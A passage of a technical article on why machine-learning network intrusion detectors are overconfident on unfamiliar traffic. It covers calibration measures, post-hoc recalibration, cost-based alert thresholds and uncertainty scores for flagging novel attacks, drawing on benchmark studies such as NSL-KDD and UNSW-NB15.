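Suppose a detector has one feature, x, scaled so that every training flow lies between −1 and 1, and its benign score minus its malicious score is 2x. At x = 1, the edge of the training data, the difference is 2 and the detector is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88% confident that the flow is benign. At x = 5, the difference is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The detector is therefore more confident at x = 5, where it has no training data, than anywhere in the training range.

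At x = −5, the same detector classifies a flow as malicious with 99.995% confidence. The theorem does not determine which label gets the high confidence, so an unusually large but harmless backup could set off a very confident false alarm.

Hein and colleagues also tested the prediction on image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories of photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. This scaling produces invalid images because pixel brightness has a maximum. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence.

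Network traffic classifiers are more exposed to this problem than image classifiers because byte counts and durations, unlike pixel values, have no natural maximum. A flow can be a hundred times larger than any in the training data. Developers can cap such features or put them on a logarithmic scale, which limits how far a flow can lie from the training data.

Dividing the raw scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not help here, because scaling the input by a large enough α offsets any constant. Hein and colleagues had more success when they trained networks to give every label equal probability on noise images. This raised the α needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, but α stayed at 9.9 for a network with 100 categories. They also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples,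 approaches equal probabilities for all labels as α grows.

Later work confirms that the problem depends on the network's design. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, bounds the raw scores and so keeps confidence from approaching 1. But the limit on confidence may still be very high, since a score difference of 10 is enough for 99.995%. Their method adds a "none" label whose score grows with the square of the network's internal values, so that it exceeds every other label's score far from the data.

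### New inputs that resemble old ones

A network may also be overconfident on an unfamiliar input because it converts the input into internal values that it also produces for familiar ones. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) calls this feature collapse and identifies it as a source of overconfident predictions. Feature collapse may explain the malware case, and why Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on animals and vehicles, averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers. The theorem explains neither, because the malware looked like ordinary encrypted web traffic and the photographs have ordinary pixel values.

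Suppose a detector measures the average size of a flow's packets and the regularity of the gaps between them. A new malware program sends a packet exactly every 60 seconds, whereas web browsing is irregular. All the attacks in the training data had unusual packet sizes, so the detector could label every training flow correctly from packet size alone. If training leaves the weight on regularity near zero, the malware produces nearly the same internal values as a web page with similar packet sizes. The later layers then treat the two alike, so if the web page gets an attack score of 0.01, the malware gets about the same score.

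Test accuracy does not show whether a network's features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks trained on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. Both performed equally well, but only one had collapsed features. A company that tests a purchased detector only on known attacks could not tell whether the detector's features had collapsed.

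Ignoring differences also allows a classifier to generalise. This probably explains why Zaro's models recognised distributed denial-of-service floods without having trained on them. It helps when a new attack resembles an old one, but hurts when the new attack resembles web browsing. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) therefore proposes a two-sided constraint that keeps the network sensitive, but not too sensitive, to changes in the input. Such constraints matter most for methods that measure how far a flow is from the training data.

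Decision trees fail in a simpler way. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a flow sent more than 2 GB, and gives every flow that reaches the same endpoint, or leaf, the same score. Suppose every training flow above 2 GB was a nightly backup, the largest of them 40 GB, so the leaf's score is 0, or benign. If an intruder then copies 900 GB of customer files to an outside server, that flow reaches the same leaf and also scores 0.

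Averaging many trees does not remove the effect, because each tree assigns the flow to one of its own outermost leaves. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that a random forest's prediction beyond the data stays close to the values of the nearest training examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes an ordinary tree's prediction in that region as flat, and presents a tree whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. An ordinary tree's confidence stays the same beyond the data instead of climbing towards 100% as a ReLU network's does, but it may already be 100% at the edge.

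### Training on half attacks and half benign traffic

Attacks are so rare on the example network that a model can reach a very low loss by labelling everything benign. Developers often prevent this by training on equal numbers of attack and benign flows. The detector then learns to recognise attacks, but its scores reflect a 50% attack rate.

Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a flow is an attack divided by the probability that it is benign. For a flow with features x and a base rate π:

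odds of attack = P(x | attack) / P(x | benign) × π / (1 − π)

The first fraction compares how common such flows are among attacks and among benign traffic. It does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same in the training data and on the network. In balanced training data π / (1 − π) equals 1, so a score s implies odds of s / (1 − s), which is simply the first fraction. Multiplying by the network's own π / (1 − π) gives the corrected odds:

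corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the training data. On the example network, π / (1 − π) is 1/49,999, so the corrected odds are 99/49,999, or about 0.002. A flow with that score therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being an attack. It would need a score of about 0.99998 to have an even chance.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its training data, needs this correction when the class proportions change. If attacks don't make up half the training data, the corrected odds must also be divided by the ratio of attacks to benign flows in that data.

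The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the AUROC or catch more attacks. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this as a check. If a classifier's AUROC differs between the training data and the data where it is used, something other than the base rate has changed, and the formula cannot be fully right.

The correction can also fail for other reasons. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) warns that the formula does not account for errors in the model itself. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on a model trained on data balanced with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. The correction did not reduce the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies (0.090 before, 0.096 after), because the artificial examples had changed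 what the rarer class looked like as well as how common it was.

Training on balanced data makes a detector overestimate the probability of an attack, so it mostly contributes to false alarms. Correcting for this lowers the estimated probability even further for attacks the detector has confidently missed. If the malware's 0.01 came from a detector trained on balanced data, the corrected probability of an attack is about one in five million. The correction formula assumes that attacks look the same as they did in training, which isn't true of new malware.

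### Does higher accuracy still bring overconfidence?

The belief that accurate networks are overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. Research in 2005 had found that small neural networks were well calibrated on problems with two labels. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their results fit the theory of growing scores, though they did not claim to have proved causation.

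*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) tested whether the trend had continued by comparing 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolutional layers as earlier networks did. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar images. Pretraining on 300 times as many images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more for calibration than its size or the amount of pretraining data.

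*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models are underconfident on familiar images, whereas earlier models tended to be overconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with a gap of 3.8 points.

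When Hekler and colleagues tested the models on distorted or unusually difficult images, confidence rose relative to accuracy in nearly all the models. Older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while newer ones moved closer to calibration because they had started out underconfident. These tests provide little evidence about new kinds of attack, though, because all the images, even the distorted ones, belonged to categories the models had been trained on.

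Security detectors probably have more in common with the older networks. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over an enormous dataset tend to be well calibrated. Models trained in repeated passes over a smaller dataset are still often overconfident, especially on tabular data, and well-calibrated models often lose their calibration when developers fine-tune them for a particular task. Developers usually train detectors in many passes over flow records, which are tabular.

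Research on language models also supports this. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made models more accurate at classification but overconfident, while training on labelled examples improved accuracy less but gave better calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the adjustment that raises its accuracy fastest also worsens its calibration.

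Training can improve calibration without reducing accuracy. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) introduces a training objective that did this, and the reinforcement-learning study also removed the extreme overconfidence while keeping the accuracy. Very high confidence is not always a fault. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier was above 99.999%, which the researchers treat as overconfidence. But this median shows only that the model was nearly certain about at least half of its images, which may be justified if the model is accurate.

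### Accuracy or missing data

Of these causes, only the continued growth of scores after the classifier labels its training examples correctly comes mainly from training for accuracy. This growth affects familiar and unfamiliar traffic alike, and developers can measure and correct it with familiar data. Developers deliberately choose the unrealistic mixture of attacks and benign flows, and they can undo most of its effect if they know the base rate of attacks.

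Softmax, ReLU networks and decision trees cause overconfidence mainly where training data are missing, and would do so even in a detector that wasn't trained for high accuracy. Feature collapse comes from both missing data and training for accuracy, because training a network to classify known attacks accurately does not push it to preserve differences that appear only in unknown attacks.

Evidence from intrusion detection suggests that missing training data matter more than growing scores. Alalawi's detectors were well calibrated on familiar records but not on a test file with new types of attack. If growing scores were the main cause, the gap between confidence and accuracy should have appeared on the familiar records too. Adding the new attacks to the training data would probably close much of the gap, but someone would first have to find and label them.

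## Calibrated scores, and what happens to them when new attacks appear

Alalawi's detectors gave trustworthy probabilities until new types of attack arrived. A company can use simple methods to check and correct its detector's probabilities before relying on them. These methods work well on familiar traffic, but they often fail on unfamiliar traffic unless someone has already labelled some of it.

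### Measuring calibration

To check a detector's calibration, a security team sorts flows with known labels into bins by the detector's confidence. In each bin, it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of flows the detector labeled correctly. Suppose a detector that labels flows as benign or malicious produces these results on 1,000 flows.

| Confidence | Flows | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
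|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% to 100% | 700 | 98% | 96% | 2 points |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence, with one point per bin. For a perfectly calibrated detector, every point lies on the diagonal where the two are equal. All three points here lie below the diagonal, so the detector is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many flows each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the middle bin's 10-point gap can look more important than it is.

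The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the flows:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of flows in bin b and N is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.039, an average gap of 3.9 percentage points. The result depends partly on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. A useless detector can also have a perfect ECE. A program that gave every flow on the example network a 0.00002 probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one flow from another.

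The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of an attack and y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign flow. A lower score is better. If every flow in a bin has confidence c, and the bin's accuracy is a, the average squared error in that bin is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (c − a)² is the penalty for poor calibration, and a(1 − a) is the refinement error. In the example, the Brier score is 0.096, and poor calibration accounts for only 0.0025 of it. For a detector with several labels, researchers often sum the squared errors over all labels, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

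When attacks are rare, missed attacks have little effect on either measure. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves that m confidently missed attacks among N items add at most m/N to the ECE. Confidently missing all 20 attack flows on the example network would therefore add at most 0.00002. Biswas tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text to hijack the language model reading it. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, one detector had an ECE of 0.062, which looks acceptable, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907.

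The attacks-only figure arguably measures missed attacks more than calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated detector would do badly on it if some attacks looked exactly like benign text. It is still closer to what a security team wants to know.

### Correcting a trained detector's probabilities

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a small function that converts its scores into better probabilities. The developer runs the model on a calibration set of labelled flows that were not used in training, then fits the function to the scores and the true labels. Guo and colleagues describe the three methods that most later studies use.

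Temperature scaling divides the raw score z by one number, T, before applying the sigmoid function:

q = σ(z / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the calibration set. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. A T above 1 lowers every confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Dividing z by T never changes its sign, so each flow keeps its label at a threshold of 0.5.

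Platt scaling fits two numbers:

q = σ(az + b)

The constant b moves every score up or down, which temperature scaling cannot do. A detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows needs such a shift. A developer has to subtract about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 49,999, from every raw score to correct the detector for the example network's base rate. Platt scaling can learn this shift from a calibration set with the network's real mixture of traffic.

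Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the calibration flows from lowest to highest score and starts with each flow's own label, 1 for attack or 0 for benign, as its probability. Wherever a probability is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the probabilities never fall. If five flows, in order of score, are benign, benign, attack, benign and attack, their probabilities start as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and end as 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. A new flow gets the probability of the calibration flows with similar scores.

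This flexibility requires many labelled attacks. In the example, the highest-scoring flow gets a probability of 100% based on a single attack. A calibration set of 100,000 random flows from the example network would contain about two attacks, so isotonic regression would have almost nothing to learn from among the high scores that trigger alerts.

Simple methods often do best on familiar data. For a 110-layer network sorting photographs into 100 categories, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. *CALIBURN* (Youssef, 2026) used isotonic regression to cut the Brier score by 30%, 32% and 63% on three network intrusion benchmarks. The raw score needed a lot of correction because it measured the probability that the traffic's behaviour had just changed, not the probability of an attack.

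For a detector with two labels, none of these methods can reverse the order of two flows. Temperature and Platt scaling preserve the order, provided that a is positive, and isotonic regression can only create ties. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that post-hoc calibration rarely changes the ranking for Android malware classifiers either, so it cannot repair a classifier whose confidence does not indicate where its errors are. Calibration does give a company a probability that it can use in calculations.

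### The threshold that minimises cost

The most useful such calculation sets the alert threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed attack costs r units, and a flow has probability p of being an attack. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent costs p × r on average. Alerting is cheaper when

1 − p < p × r, which means p > 1 / (1 + r)

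*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With the earlier figures of $10 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a missed attack flow, r is 500 and the company should investigate any flow with at least a 0.2% chance of being an attack. The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

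Elkan warns that every cost has to be measured from the same baseline. For example, an analyst's time costs $10 whether the alert is real or false, so a company that counts it for false alarms should count it for real ones too. Counting it for both changes the threshold here by less than 1%, but it matters when the two costs are closer together.

The rule fails if p is wrong. Suppose the company applies the 0.2% threshold to scores from a detector whose training data was half attacks. On the example network, a flow that this detector scores at 0.002 has about a one in 25 million chance of being an attack, so the company would investigate flows 50,000 times less likely to be attacks than it intended. Overconfidence in the benign label causes too few alerts instead. The new malware's corrected probability is about one in five million, so under the rule the company would raise an alert only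 if a missed attack cost at least five million times as much as a false alarm.

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, tends to rank items correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For such a classifier, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment instead of calculating it.

### When the traffic changes

Calibration methods assume that the calibration set resembles the data the detector will score. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale test of calibration when the data changes. They calibrated image, text and advertising classifiers on familiar data, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For photographs in ten categories, they used 80 distortions, counting each strength of an effect such as blur separately. Temperature scaling reduced the median expected calibration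 error (ECE) across these distortions from 0.127 to 0.049. The 75th-percentile ECE, which reflects harder distortions, was still 0.180 with temperature scaling, compared with 0.288 without it.

The advertising data are closer to network flows, since each record is a row of numbers and categories. Ovadia and colleagues altered them by replacing a growing share of the category values with random ones. On the altered data, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse median Brier score than the uncorrected model (0.391 against 0.385), while averaging ten separately trained networks gave a better one (0.366). Accuracy and calibration declined with every method as the data moved further from the training set.

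Alalawi tested intrusion detectors on a change that matters more to a security team, the arrival of new attacks. The official test file of one benchmark, NSL-KDD, contains 17 types of attack that its training file lacks. The other benchmark, UNSW-NB15, has the same nine attack families in both files. For each benchmark, Alalawi trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on 60% of the training file, used 20% for calibration, and kept 20% to test the models on familiar data. Alalawi then used the official test file to test them on changed data. A further experiment used a quarter of that file as a labelled calibration sample and the rest as the test.

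| ECE | Familiar data | Official test file, uncorrected | After temperature scaling on the original data | After isotonic regression on labelled test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD, random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
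| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

Recalibrating on the original data could hardly have helped, because the detectors were already well calibrated on those data, which contained no information about the new attacks. Temperature scaling made the random forest on NSL-KDD more confident, which made matters worse.

The difference between training and test data does not alone explain the gap between the two benchmarks. Alalawi trained a separate classifier to tell training records from test records, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. Both test files are therefore easy to distinguish from the training data, but calibration collapsed only where the test file contained new types of attack.

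*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) supports this reading with another benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A random forest had an ECE of 0.002 on a random sample of traffic and 0.018 on later traffic with the same kinds of attack. When the later traffic included seven attack families missing from the training data, the ECE rose to 0.734. Part of that increase was unavoidable, because the classifier had to name each attack and could not name a family it had never seen. The false-positive rate was only 0.1%, so the new attacks went undetected.

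Recalibrating a classifier on familiar malware can also make its scores worse on new types. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, trained a neural network to recognise Android malware from a graph of which functions in an app call which others. They withheld one of four malware types at a time and fitted several calibration methods to 200 apps that included none of the withheld type. On known types, Platt scaling reduced the cross-entropy loss from 0.503 to 0.457. On withheld types, every calibration method increased the loss, which was 0.763 without calibration, 0.815 with Platt scaling and 1.066 with a method that also used 16 measurements of the app's graph.

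The comparison has two weaknesses. Three quarters of the calibration apps were malware, compared with half of the test apps, so the calibration methods may have done worse partly because they had learned the wrong proportion of malware. Also, when a type was missing from its training data, the uncorrected network classified only 58% of the apps correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. Calibration can do little for a classifier that weak. Still, the study suggests that a more elaborate correction is riskier because it fits the familiar data more closely.

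### More attacks caught, more false alarms

On NSL-KDD, recalibrating with about 100 labelled records from the new setting was enough to reduce XGBoost's ECE from 0.206 to 0.047. Using more than 500 brought no steady further improvement. Recalibrating with the full sample of 5,636 records also changed which records XGBoost labelled correctly.

| Type of record | Labelled correctly before | Labelled correctly after |
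|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 95% |
| Denial of service | 83% | 86% |
| Probe (scanning for weaknesses) | 64% | 77% |
| Remote-to-Local (an outsider gains access) | 8% | 55% |
| User-to-Root (a user takes over administrator rights) | 10% | 18% |

The User-to-Root result is mostly noise, since there were only about 50 such records and the figure varied widely between runs. The Remote-to-Local result is large. It is consistent with the rule that calibration cannot reorder flows, because that rule applies to detectors with two labels. With five labels, Alalawi fitted a separate isotonic function to each label's score and then rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1, which can change the label with the highest probability. The uncorrected detector had given "normal" too much probability on the new test file. Recalibration reduced it, so attack labels had the highest probability more often.

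The detector also mislabelled 5% of benign flows instead of 3%, which on the example network would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day instead of 30,000. If all 20 attack flows were of the Remote-to-Local type, it would catch 11 of them instead of one or two, so each additional attack flow caught would come with roughly 2,100 more false alarms. At $10 a false alarm and $5,000 an attack flow, the company would spend an extra $200,000 a day to save about $47,000.

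This estimate applies the benchmark's settings to a network where attacks are far rarer. About 57% of the records in the NSL-KDD test file are attacks, and the calibration functions were fitted to that proportion. Functions fitted to the example network's own traffic would reflect how rare attacks are there, so they would raise far fewer alarms but also lose much of the gain on Remote-to-Local attacks.

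The figure of 100 labelled records depends on the same proportion, as each sample of 100 contained 57 attacks. On the example network, 100 random flows have about a 0.2% chance of containing an attack, and finding 57 attacks would mean labelling about 2.9 million flows, nearly three days of traffic. Analysts could label only the flows that look suspicious, but they would miss the new attacks that the detector had confidently scored as benign. Even on the benchmark, the samples of 100 included no User-to-Root attacks, and each covered between four and eight of the 17 new types.

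### New attacks that resemble benign traffic

Detectors can catch some kinds of attack that were not in their training data. Alalawi trained XGBoost to separate attacks from benign traffic on UNSW-NB15, leaving out one of seven attack families at a time. In six of the seven cases, the detector caught at least 98% of the withheld family. The exception was Fuzzers, programs that send malformed or random input to a system to find a way to crash it. The detector caught 90% of them when they were in the training data and 40% when they were not. On average, it gave the withheld Fuzzers a 59% probability of being benign.

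Alalawi then measured how easily a separate classifier could tell each family from benign traffic and from the other attacks. Fuzzers were the hardest to tell from benign traffic, with an AUROC of 0.94, while every other family reached at least 0.997. Resemblance to other attacks mattered less. The detector caught nearly all Shellcode (code that an attacker injects into a running program) and Worms, even though both were even easier to distinguish from the other attacks than Fuzzers were.

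The pattern fits feature collapse, where a detector treats a new attack like the benign traffic it resembles. But it depends on results from one family, which was also the hardest to detect when the detector had trained on it, and Alalawi presents it as an association. Detection rates on the withheld families were also much higher in Alalawi's experiments than in Zaro's, where the average was between 23% and 76%. Zaro held the detectors to a false-positive rate of about 1%, whereas Alalawi used the default threshold, which may explain some of the difference.

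When Alalawi recalibrated the detector on a labelled sample that included Fuzzers, the share of Fuzzers it caught fell from 40% to 34%. Its probabilities became more accurate, but its scores still did not separate Fuzzers from benign traffic. Telling them apart would require retraining with labelled Fuzzers or adding new features.

### Recalibrating or moving the threshold

A security team that has labelled some new traffic could use the labels only to choose a better threshold. Alalawi compared the two uses on NSL-KDD, with all attack types combined into one. A missed attack cost 5, 10 or 20 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the average cost per record at a ratio of 10, where the cost-minimising threshold is 1/11 and a false alarm costs 1.

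| | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores, threshold 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Uncorrected scores, threshold 1/11 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Uncorrected scores, threshold chosen on the labelled sample | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Recalibrated scores, threshold 1/11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Applying the formula to uncorrected scores did much worse than alerting on every record, which would have had a cost of about 0.43 because 43% of the records are normal. Recalibration cut XGBoost's cost by 92%, but moving the threshold achieved the same reduction without changing the probabilities. For the random forest, moving the threshold worked better than recalibration. At a ratio of 20, its cost was 0.12 with the chosen threshold and 0.35 with recalibration.

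Most of the saving therefore comes from having labels for the new traffic and putting the threshold in the right place. Recalibration has two advantages that this comparison leaves out. A company can recalculate the threshold from the formula whenever its costs change, instead of searching for a new one. Recalibration also improves the probabilities for individual types of attack, which a single threshold for all attacks cannot do.

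Moving the threshold works only if the detector still ranks attacks above benign traffic, which it sometimes largely does. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, two sets of models tested on later traffic kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, but caught only 8% of attacks at their old thresholds. A model that used only the paper's new entropy features lost much of its ranking ability as well, with an AUROC of 0.65.

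*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* shows how hard it can be to distinguish these cases by calibration alone. The study tested a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against two days of traffic from CIC-DDoS2019, a benchmark of denial-of-service floods. The model initially labelled nearly everything benign, and its ECE was above 0.9 on both days. Platt scaling on the labelled earliest 10% of each day's traffic reduced the ECE to 0.11 on one day and 0.02 on the other.

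On the day with an ECE of 0.02, the detector had become fairly good. The correlation between its labels and the true ones, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, rose from −0.08 to about 0.7. On the other day the correlation never exceeded 0.26, because the detector had barely ranked floods above benign traffic to begin with. The ECE improved greatly on both days, so a team that watched only the ECE would have missed this difference.

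False alarms rose on both days. On the day that went well, the false-positive rate climbed from 0.8% to 26.8%, which on the example network would mean 268,000 false alarms a day instead of 8,000. About 97% of the flows in these captures are attacks, so labelling a doubtful flow as an attack was usually correct.

Alalawi's results have a similar limit, since both benchmarks contain simulated traffic and far more attacks than a company network would see. The detectors also used fixed, untuned settings. Above all, the remedy needs labels from the new setting, so it can be used only after someone has found the new attacks.

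## Measuring uncertainty to spot unfamiliar traffic, and the false alarms it adds

Recalibration needs labelled examples of the new attacks. Without them, a company can still look for new attacks by measuring how unfamiliar each flow is and raising an alert when the measurement passes a threshold. This novelty flag runs alongside the classifier, so it can raise an alert on a flow that the classifier labelled benign.

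### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. A low value suggests that the flow is unfamiliar. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, used two close relatives of it, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the entropy of all of them:

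H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the probability of label k. Entropy is zero when the classifier gives one label a probability of 1 and highest when it gives every label the same probability. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit.

For a detector with only two labels, the three scores rank flows in the same order, because each depends only on the top probability. The malware that the example company's detector labelled benign with 99% confidence therefore looks familiar on all three.

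Tran and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the classifier's label was right from the original features and extra information such as the classifier's probabilities. The second model outperformed both simple scores on two intrusion datasets. But it learns from errors on labelled traffic, so it would probably also accept a new attack that resembles correctly labelled web browsing.

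The energy score uses information that softmax discards. It is computed from the raw scores f_k:

E = −T log Σ exp(f_k / T)

The logarithm is natural, and T is a constant that researchers usually set to 1. In the earlier example, a familiar web page had raw scores of 9, 5 and 5, and unfamiliar malware had 1, −3 and −3. Softmax gives both a 96% probability of being benign, but their energies are −9.04 and −1.04. Higher energy means the input is less familiar, so a threshold of −5 would flag the malware and pass the web page. The method works without retraining on any trained network that outputs at least two raw scores.

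Energy fails when the raw scores are misleading. In a ReLU network, the highest raw score can keep growing as a flow moves away from the training data, so the energy keeps falling and the flow looks more familiar than anything in training. Energy also fails under feature collapse. If malware produces the same internal values as a web page, it gets the same raw scores and the same energy.

### Distance from the training data

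A network's internal values can also show how unusual a flow is. The developer runs the training flows through the network, records the values in one of its inner layers, and calculates their mean m and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the values vary and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new flow with internal values z is then

d = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m))

Suppose a layer has two values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A flow with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, while a flow with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is extreme by itself.

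Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, fitted one such distribution to benign traffic and another to attacks, then measured each new packet's distance from the distribution for its predicted label. They also tried a normalising flow, a model (unrelated to network flows) that learns a series of reversible transformations between the neural network's internal values and a simple bell-shaped distribution. The model can then calculate how probable any new set of values is without assuming the original values follow a bell curve.

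Distance scores depend on the network keeping familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. Feature collapse places the malware that contacts its operator every 60 seconds close to the web pages, so its distance is small. Constraints that keep the network sensitive to changes in its input can reduce the problem, but they don't help if the input features don't capture the difference.

### Disagreement between models

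Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights w, given the training data D, and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. One approximation, called variational inference, fits a simple distribution over the weights, draws several sets of weights from it, and averages their predictions. An ensemble is a cruder alternative, in which the developer trains several models separately and averages their predictions. A random forest is already an ensemble of trees.

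The spread of the predictions makes it possible to separate two kinds of doubt. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data and shrinks when someone adds them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with the remote logins of which one in ten is an attack and no feature shows which, and more examples do not remove it. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference:

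epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The table applies the formula to two models that each estimate the probability that a flow is an attack.

| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in each of the first two rows, so total entropy is the same for both. In the first row, the models confidently predict opposite answers, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the right one. In the second row, the models all predict about 50% because the flow is ambiguous, and collecting more flows like it would not help.

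In the last row, the method fails on the malware because both models learned from the same data, in which packet size alone separated attacks from benign traffic. Both score the malware at 1%, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The trees in a random forest can agree for a similar reason, as when they all label the 900 GB theft benign. Talpini and colleagues warn that simple Bayesian networks can also be overconfident far from the training data.

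A high catch rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much familiar traffic they flagged. In *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023) trained a Bayesian neural network on CIC-IDS2017 packets, withholding all denial-of-service attacks. For each packet, they drew many sets of weights and recorded the gap between the top two probabilities each time. They flagged a packet if its gaps differed significantly from those of correctly labelled packets, or matched those of correctly labelled packets in more than one category. This caught 89.1% of the withheld attack packets at a 5% significance level and 86.9% at 0.1%.

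Wong and colleagues don't report how many familiar packets the rule flags, which matters because a rule that flagged every packet would catch 100% of the attacks. The number can't be worked out from the significance level, because the level affects the rule's two conditions in opposite ways. A stricter level makes it harder to conclude that a packet differs from the rest, but easier to conclude that it matches several categories.

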